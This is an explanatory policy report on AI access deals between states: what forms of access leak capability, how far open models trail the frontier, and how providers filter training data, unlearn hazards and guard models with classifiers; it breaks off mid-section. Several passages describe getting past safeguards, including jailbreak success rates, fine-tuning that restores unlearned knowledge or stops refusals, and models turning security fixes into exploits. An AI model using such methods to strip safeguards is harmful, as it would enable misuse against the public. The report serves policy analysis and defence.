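# Can countries share the benefits of AI without transferring dangerous capability?

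## What is shared and what is withheld in an AI access deal

In an AI access deal, a state agrees not to build frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time) and in return receives some of the benefits of AI built by others. The state or company that grants access is the provider, and the state that receives it is the recipient. The idea draws on the nuclear bargain, in which states renounced nuclear weapons and got help with reactors.

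*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains one of the fullest draft treaties. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require its approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they take the risk seriously. For hesitant states, they suggest inducements such as "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", with sanctions as a fallback. They concede that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

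*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a more explicit exchange. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders cannot undercut them. Benefit-sharing would compensate members for what they give up under the other two commitments.

An access deal fails if the benefit it shares includes the dangerous capability. If the provider hands over a copy of a frontier model, the recipient gets what its own programme would have taken years to produce, and it can leave the agreement and keep the copy. O'Keefe warns that a state could defect and keep the shared computing power and models. But if the offer is so limited that nothing could leak from it, no state has a reason to sign. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described this tension for a proposed international body that would spread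 access to advanced AI, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still listed it as an open question.

Proposals also differ over which capabilities are dangerous, and therefore over what the provider must withhold. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about the ability to build more powerful AI, so a bank using today's models does not undermine their treaty. O'Keefe also includes the ability to help with catastrophic misuse, such as engineering a pathogen. A recipient could get such help through ordinary paid access, even if the model never leaves the provider's computers.

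### Building a model and running it

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. An automated training process sets the weights by working through enormous amounts of data and adjusting them until the model performs well. Training is the expensive step. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites estimates of $78 million for the computing power that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. But the finished weights are stored in a file, and a copy works as well as the original, so whoever holds them can run, copy and retrain the model without paying for the first training run.

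Inference is running a finished model to produce outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, but someone else might use the same method to stop the model from refusing requests. Training, fine-tuning and inference all need computing power, or compute, which specialists measure in chips or arithmetic operations. Much of the hardware can be used for any of the three.

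An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and get the outputs. The model's weights stay on those computers. The provider can log the requests, refuse some of them, or close the account.

### Seven forms of access

Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, sort benefit-sharing by whether the provider shares the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, or a portion of the financial proceeds. Money gives the recipient the most freedom and transfers no AI capability by itself, although a government can spend it on chips. The table lists ways to share resources and finished systems, roughly in order of how much the provider hands over.

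| Form of access | What the recipient gets | What it could keep when access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A finished product, such as a chatbot or a tutoring tool | The documents it produced, and staff who know how to use such tools |
| API use | The right to call the model from its own software | That software, and a store of outputs on which it could train another model (distillation) |
| Hosted customization | A model adapted to its data and tasks, with the weights on the provider's side | Cleaned and labelled data, and knowledge of which adaptations worked |
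| Sealed local installation | A model on machines in its own territory, with the weights locked against reading | The machines, and the weights as well if it breaks the seal |
| Compute | Chips, or time on chips in someone else's data centre | Any model it trained, and the chips if they stand on its soil |
| Open weights | The weights themselves, free to download | A working model, permanently, with the freedom to alter it |
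| Training know-how | Algorithms, data methods, trained engineers | The ability to build successors, given enough compute |

The table's order is rough, and compute fits it worst, because the same number of chips can belong near the top or near the bottom depending on where they are. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw time on a remote data centre, which makes that time about as recoverable as an API account. But *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sets out the case that if the data centre is inside the recipient's borders, the host government could use its physical access to steal weights more easily, or seize the building if it believed a breakthrough was near. One of the parallels is Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956.

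Know-how comes last because nobody can take it back and because it can be used to build further models. On its own, it may be worth little. Dennis and colleagues note that knowledge of training methods could spread widely while only the few organisations that also have the chips and data can train advanced models. Open weights lack this limit because the expensive training is already done. Dennis and colleagues write that once a capability has spread this way, recalling it becomes practically impossible, even if someone later discovers a safety problem.

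The hardest choice, in the middle of the table, is whether to share a model's weights or only API access to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) considers this choice for a hypothetical frontier model that the United States and its allies have trained together. The partnership could serve every member through one central API, which would be more secure because it reduces the risk of theft or misuse. But members may still want the weights, and running the model in several countries would reduce delays. Belfield's alternative is to transfer the weights securely to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would fine-tune the model for local uses and offer API access domestically. An international inspectorate would monitor the licensees for copying and for fine-tuning that adds dangerous capabilities, much as inspectors track low-enriched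 uranium from the enrichment plant to the power station.

The analogy with uranium is weakest for detecting diversion, where the scheme most needs it. Inspectors can notice when uranium is missing from a power station, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so finding every licensed copy where it should be doesn't show whether unlicensed copies exist. Belfield makes the transfer conditional on a sufficiently secure information system, but also reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Protection against a determined state begins at the fourth level.

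### Three measures of what an access deal gives away

Arguments about access tend to run together effects that can move in opposite directions. Three measures keep them apart.

*Capability in use* is what the recipient can do only while access lasts, and *retained capability* is what it can still do afterward. In principle, one could measure both by giving the recipient the same tasks before, during and after access. The drop in performance when access ends measures capability in use, and any remaining gain over the starting level measures the retained capability that the deal added.

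*Research acceleration* is how much sooner the recipient develops a capability of its own because it had access. If a state would have built a model of a given strength at time T₀ unaided, and builds it at T₁ with access, the acceleration is T₀ − T₁. Nobody observes T₀, so it has to be estimated from a forecast or a comparison with similar states. This makes research acceleration the least certain of the three measures and probably the easiest to dispute in a negotiation.

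Suppose a health ministry uses a frontier model through an API. In forty district hospitals, the model drafts referral letters, sorts incoming cases by urgency and checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If the provider closes the account, all of this stops the same day. The ministry keeps its letters, the software it wrote around the model and clerks who have learned to write good prompts, but none of these can check prescriptions. The deal gives the ministry a lot of capability in use and almost no retained capability. That is nearly ideal for the provider, but not for a ministry that has let go the pharmacists who used to check prescriptions by hand.

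How much the deal accelerates AI research depends on who can use the account besides the hospitals. If engineers at a state laboratory use it to write and debug training code, the deal could help the country build its own frontier model sooner, even if nothing leaks through the health service.

If the provider handed over the weights of a model two years behind the frontier instead of offering an API, the prescription checks would probably get worse, though perhaps not by much. The ministry would keep the whole model when the contract ended, so retained capability would be at its maximum. Whether this is a worse deal for the provider depends on how much harm someone could do with such a model, and on how much of that capability the recipient could have downloaded for free.

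The possible benefits O'Keefe lists affect these measures differently. They include subsidized access to deployed frontier models, help with tailoring models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, domestic capacity-building, and cash. Subsidized access and inference capacity mostly raise capability in use, as long as the provider keeps control of the chips. Capacity-building is meant to last, so it raises retained capability by design, and it may also add to research acceleration if it trains machine-learning engineers. O'Keefe asks that benefit-sharing both empower recipients and be robust to their defection, but some items on the list meet one of these requirements much better than the other.

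The same tension appears in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It combines three aims: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Redistribution is easy to reconcile with non-proliferation, but technology transfer is not, at least where the technology is general-purpose, because an engineer who can adapt a large model to a local language has already learned part of what it takes to train one.

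A deal can do damage without leaking a whole model. Dennis and colleagues point to formal models of AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap between the leader and those behind. A state that had thought the race was lost may then decide it is worth entering. Dennis and colleagues prefer, at least at first, controlled access through APIs, with limits on how far users can modify the model. This would limit retained capability but do less to limit acceleration, since researchers can learn from a model and work with its help without modifying it.

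### Access without capability as dependence

Many prospective recipients object to the aim of containing the technology. Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology independently, in line with its own values and interests. By that standard, a deal is bad if it lets a recipient use highly capable AI but retain nothing and develop its own no faster, however well the deal contains the technology. They give restrictions on developing competing models, which are the purpose of an access deal, as an example of a condition that could undermine a recipient's independence. They add that a provider with geopolitical motives may see the resulting influence over the recipient as an advantage.

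Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, take the objection further. They argue that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that states of the Global Majority (roughly, the countries outside the rich West) want control over AI for their own development and sovereignty as AI economies. The concern has precedent in several international health agreements, under which poorer countries have given access to genetic resources but usually failed to receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in exchange. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that a country with market leverage, such as India, might demand both access to frontier models and the means to develop such models locally. That would give it retained capability and research acceleration, the two things the provider is trying to withhold, so better-designed APIs or locks will not settle the disagreement.

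Events in 2026 gave the objection more force. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes Anthropic's announcement that it was extending access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, though it later lifted the restriction. By July, Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US government had also asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, but it had reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits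 Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

These were close allies, and none of them had given up a frontier programme in exchange for the access it lost. A state that had done so would have less to fall back on. Dennis and colleagues anticipated that a recipient that plans around a benefit and then loses it can end up more vulnerable than before the offer, and they call for commitment and accountability mechanisms. But a provider that could not switch off access would lose its means of enforcing the deal.

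How much a recipient loses when its access is cut off depends on how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or freely downloadable ones. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call this gap the frontier premium. A large premium makes access a strong inducement and losing it a serious blow. If the premium is small, a recipient can switch to an open-weight model, but it also had little reason to give up anything for access in the first place. Rival offers shrink the premium further. In June 2026 G7 leaders discussed opening advanced US models to "trusted partners", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. China was promoting free AI to developing countries that same month, according to Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026).

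## How much economic benefit small, narrow or older models deliver

The simplest way to separate the benefits of AI from its dangers is to share a lesser model and withhold the best one. A lesser model can be narrow (built for a single job), small, or some months old. A narrow system can stay harmless indefinitely, but an old general model is about as dangerous as frontier models were when it was new.

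### Narrow systems

A weather-forecasting model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict a later one. A mammography model marks the places on a breast X-ray that a radiologist should check. Neither can write code or help anyone train a larger model, and prompting can't change that because neither takes instructions. A provider could permanently give away the weights of such a system without giving up anything an access deal is meant to protect.

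But a narrow model does only one job. In the health ministry example, a mammography model would help the radiologists but couldn't draft referral letters or check prescriptions. The ministry would need a separate system for each job, with its own training data and upkeep, and for many jobs nobody has built one. General models are attractive largely because they handle work that is too small or too local to justify building a dedicated product.

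Narrow systems are also safe only if their task is safe. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Antares is narrow in the same sense as a mammography model, but a list of vulnerabilities is as useful to attackers as to defenders. A provider would still have to check the safety of its narrow systems subject by subject.

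### Small general models

A small model has fewer weights and runs on cheaper hardware, which suits a recipient with few chips. Small models have about the same measured ability as older flagship models. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro against several American models. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's combined scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, with overlapping margins of error. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of about eight months earlier.

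*Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. So a limit on model size works roughly like a delay of up to a year in access to that performance.

A small model can come close to the frontier in individual skills even if it is less useful overall. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten break-in scenarios based on unpublished vulnerabilities, one of which allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. In some of the scenarios, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, regularly beat Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the evaluation. Lebovic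 adds that the small model is not a drop-in replacement for Opus. This makes sharing such a model worse for a provider, because the recipient could get near-frontier attack skill without near-frontier usefulness.

A model's size may also be becoming a less reliable guide to its capability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes another comparatively small model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that matched the leading public American models in August.

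### How far open models trail the frontier

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so most measurements of lag compare open models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI publishes regular estimates of this lag. CAISI (2026) followed its DeepSeek test with an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Independent analysts have also made comparisons. *How far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, pools results from 17 benchmarks (standard tests). scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, examines Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The newest figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

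All of these estimates look backward: they give the time since the frontier stood where the trailing model stands now.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, spring 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
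| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months on one index, 4.4–5.3 on another |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 93 days and 177 days |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking only, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

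Much of the spread comes from what each index measures. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best predict the actual scores. This puts AI models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better.

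That test is lenient, and the average lag grows from four months to six if the open model must score strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has climbed 14 points a year since September 2024, which saw the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI warns that four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading labs don't release all of their best models.

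On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 looked only about six weeks behind. scaling01 points out that short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software tools, make up 58% of that index. scaling01 reads it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. If that reading is right, the case for sharing older models is slightly stronger, because their usefulness would trail by less than their capability does. Raschka uses a different Artificial Analysis index, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

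Private tests show open models lagging further behind the frontier than public tests do, probably because developers train toward the public ones. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same. It found that the gap was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, and suggests that it is longer still on real work. Private tests may overstate the lag, however, because testers often run open models through third-party services to keep their questions private, and some of those services degrade the model.

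The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's count when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, and it will keep growing by a day each day until the next strong open release. Distillation from stronger models may help keep these lags short.

The hacking rows in the table are the most worrying for an access deal. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability, so a provider that chose it for being six months behind overall would have underestimated its hacking ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, was much weaker in hacking than in science, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in a joint preliminary test. But AISI had measured hacking lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has since shrunk.

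### What a trailing model is good for

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single lag figure hides which capabilities trail. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates this when the model is compared with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
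| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in existing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult security challenges | 71% | 32% |

A model eight months behind the frontier is nearly as good on the top rows and far worse on the bottom ones. This is consistent with CAISI's scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which is 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On an easier task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time. A clerk who reads every referral letter before sending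 it would hardly notice the difference on the easier task.

A trailing model is worth most on work well within its ability, so its value depends on how good it is in absolute terms. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind the frontier, and Kimi K3 was not much closer, at 95 days. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. In the meantime, frontier models had become good enough for paid work, and open models later did too.

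A programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models* says they have access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes choose a small Qwen model that runs locally, because it automates the boring parts and makes them supervise the rest closely.

Customer spending is harder to interpret. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue tracked daily use of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, from May to September 2025. The site handles about 1% of global spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models accounted for close to 80% of the tokens (the word-sized units providers bill by) and nearly 96% of the revenue. According to Conffab's summary of the study, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. Nagle and Yue calculate that customers could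 cut their average spending by more than 70%, or about $25 billion a year worldwide, by switching to open models where it makes sense.

The low use of open models could mean that less capable models would be good enough for most work, and that habit, switching costs or ignorance keeps customers away from them. It could also mean that customers are paying for the last 10% of performance. Nagle's point that OpenRouter attracts customers who are unusually willing to use open models strengthens the second reading, because even those customers mostly didn't use them.

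Users have since shifted toward open-weight models, which handled 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in Tunguz's latest snapshot, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. If open models were still 87% cheaper, though, closed models would be collecting more than three-quarters of the revenue from less than a third of the tokens. The price difference may have shrunk since then. In July, Tunguz (2026) put the median open-weight frontier model only about 15% below GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was roughly 90% below.

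When two models can do the same work, using the cheaper one often saves a lot of money. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, and AISI cautions that real computing costs may differ.

### What a lag buys

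Suppose the economic value of the best available model doubles every D months. A model that trails it by L months then delivers 2^(−L/D) of the best model's value. If value doubles every year, a model six months behind delivers 2^(−0.5), or about 71%, of the best model's value.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody has measured for economic value. People have instead measured the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a human. For software work, scaling01 puts the doubling time at about four months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks was 4.7 months. The last column below shows the share if value grew as fast as the length of software tasks.

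| Lag | Share delivered if value doubles yearly | Share delivered if value doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 59% |
| 4 months | 79% | 50% |
| 6 months | 71% | 35% |
| 8 months | 63% | 25% |

A model's economic value probably grows more slowly than the length of the tasks it can do, since a task that takes twice as long is not always worth twice as much. Slow adoption also limits the benefit of a better model, which won't help an office that has no use for the present one. According to Interconnects, many companies are probably pushing AI agents on staff who get very little out of them so far. If the newest model reaches one workplace in ten, and an older one, worth 71% as much per workplace, is cheap enough to reach two in ten, the older model delivers 42% more value in total. For a country with little AI in use, price and staff training may matter more than a few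 months of model progress.

If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, and the frontier reaches that level in April, a model that trails by six months reaches it in October. The lag delays the danger by six months, however fast economic value grows. Defenders can use that time, but the recipient still reaches the threshold.

AISI counted Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match its overall score by March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. But the delay in general capability may have been closer to seven months, since scaling01 also rated Anthropic's public model Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview, and Raschka's index put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Fable 5 by early November. This is weak evidence, because the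 two indexes differ and neither measures hacking alone.

A provider could instead fix a ceiling and never share anything above it, so that its own models would never take the recipient past the threshold. But if the value of the best model doubles every year, the shared model delivers half of that value after one year and a quarter after two, which gives the recipient more reason to leave the deal each year. This problem largely disappears if the agreement also halts frontier development, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would, because the provider then has no much better model to withhold.

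Free models limit the value of both designs. A state that can download a model three months behind the frontier gains little from being promised one six months behind, unless the promise includes chips, support or a lower price. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models. If they imposed restrictions, models already downloaded would keep working but gradually fall behind, and an offer of a six-month-old American model would become much more attractive.

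### The case that value sits at the frontier

All of this assumes that the work a trailing model can't do is about as valuable as the rest. It may be the most valuable work, and the work that recipients most want done.

Small differences in reliability matter most clearly in long autonomous tasks, where errors compound. If a job has twenty steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.6% of the time finishes it about 93% of the time. CAISI's scores implied those per-step success rates for an easy task, where the difference looked negligible. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the gap, but a small lead per step can still determine whether a human has to supervise.

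AISI's tests support the same conclusion. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

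Some users value that lead highly. One, writing in Interconnects, would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools and expects the best closed labs always to have the most efficient models at a given cost. CAISI's test results don't support that expectation so far. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match in ability and price, on five of the seven cost comparisons.

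In science, a trailing model answers questions with known answers nearly as well as the best one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and doctoral-level problems, against 79% for GPT-5.5. The gap is wider on harder problems. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Being first also matters in discovery, so a laboratory with last year's model may find that others have already solved the problems it can solve. A recipient would still benefit from whatever those others publish, but not from what they patent or keep secret.

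Cyber defence is the hardest case. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, because defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar open ones. A recipient that gets only trailing models has no head start, because its defenders and attackers receive the same capability at about the same time. Attackers may also need less capability than defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

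Trailing models have some defensive value. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both at developing working exploits. A hospital that wants to find its weaknesses before an attacker does needs a model at least as good as the attacker's, and the provider can't supply one early without also supplying much of the skill an attacker would use.

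## Removing or restricting dangerous skills in a useful model

A provider could remove only the dangerous skills from its best model and share that, instead of sharing an older model. The recipient would then have frontier performance in most of its work and much weaker performance in areas where it could do serious harm. This works only if the dangerous skills can be separated from the useful ones, and how separable they are varies a lot by domain.

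### How far useful and dangerous skills overlap

Finding a software flaw to fix it takes largely the same skill as finding one to exploit it. A defender reads the code, spots the mistake, works out what an intruder could do with it, and often builds a small demonstration to prove the flaw is real. An attacker takes the same steps, then uses the demonstration in an attack instead of writing a fix. Both need the ability to read and write code, which many customers pay for, so a model trained to be excellent at programming will tend to be good at hacking.

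The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is smaller in biology. A district hospital can interpret blood tests, and a school can teach genetics, without knowing how to grow a dangerous virus in quantity. But a few people do need such knowledge, including some who develop medicines. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

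### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A language model learns most of its facts from text, so a developer can try to keep a subject out of the model by removing it from the training data. Software first searches the data for telltale terms and flags the documents that contain them. A classifier (a small model trained to sort texts) then identifies which of the flagged documents are hazardous. The developer removes those and trains the model from scratch on the remaining data.

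In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on such text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering caused no measurable loss on unrelated tests.

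An Anthropic team got a weaker result the same year in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over chance, which was small to begin with.

Filtering is attractive for an access deal because the protection is in the weights and could survive their transfer. It probably protects better against a lone individual than against a state, because a government with its own biologists could assemble three hundred million tokens of text, roughly three thousand books. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied to them during use, for instance by a search tool. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, and a larger one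 may infer more of what is missing.

Filtering training data probably won't work as well for hacking. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into computers, but the model would still learn the underlying skill from ordinary code, and removing enough of that code to prevent this would make the model no longer useful for programming.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from existing models, a process they call unlearning. The developer collects one set of texts on the hazardous subject and another on ordinary subjects. Further training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the hazardous texts while preserving it on the ordinary ones.

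Li, Pan and colleagues introduced a widely used version in 2024, together with a set of multiple-choice questions called the WMDP benchmark. On a model of 7 billion weights, unlearning had these effects:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The one-point loss in general knowledge understates the damage, because the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The cybersecurity result is also less useful than it looks, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model can break into computer systems.

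The larger problem is that fine-tuning can restore the removed knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues showed in 2025 that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods they tested. Such methods seem to suppress knowledge more than erase it, so they are a poor safeguard when the recipient will hold the model's weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues proposed a sturdier method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also from 2025. During training, text on the unwanted subject changes only a reserved group of weights, which the developer deletes at the end. When they removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring that knowledge took seven times as many steps as after ordinary unlearning. The method also tolerates mislabelled documents better than filtering does. But an access deal would need a much narrower removal, because a health ministry would have no use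 for a model without any biology.

### Leaving the skill in and filtering its use

A provider that runs the model on its own computers can leave the skill in place and use classifiers to check each request, as well as the answer as the model produces it. If a classifier detects a forbidden subject, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the system for GPT-5.6 can also pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account.

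In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that automated attempts to extract forbidden answers succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% against a guarded one. But the guarded model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it cost about 24% more to run. A successor system, which Anthropic researchers described in January 2026, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and cost far less to run. Low refusal rates are to be expected because these systems were built around weapons questions, which few ordinary users ask.

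Hacking has been harder to filter without also blocking harmless requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still be some way from anything dangerous. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the safeguards, which also cover biology, chemistry and distillation, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour.

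When the cyber classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. In effect, the user had an older model for hacking and a frontier model for nearly everything else. This is better for most recipients than an older model for everything, and it withholds about as much hacking capability.

Filters can fail. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Filters also work only while the provider keeps the model's weights. A recipient that has the weights can run the model without any filter, and a model trained on the original's outputs might not inherit its safeguards.

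### Giving the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users

A filter that stops attackers also hinders professional defenders, so Anthropic and OpenAI exempt approved users from some safeguards.

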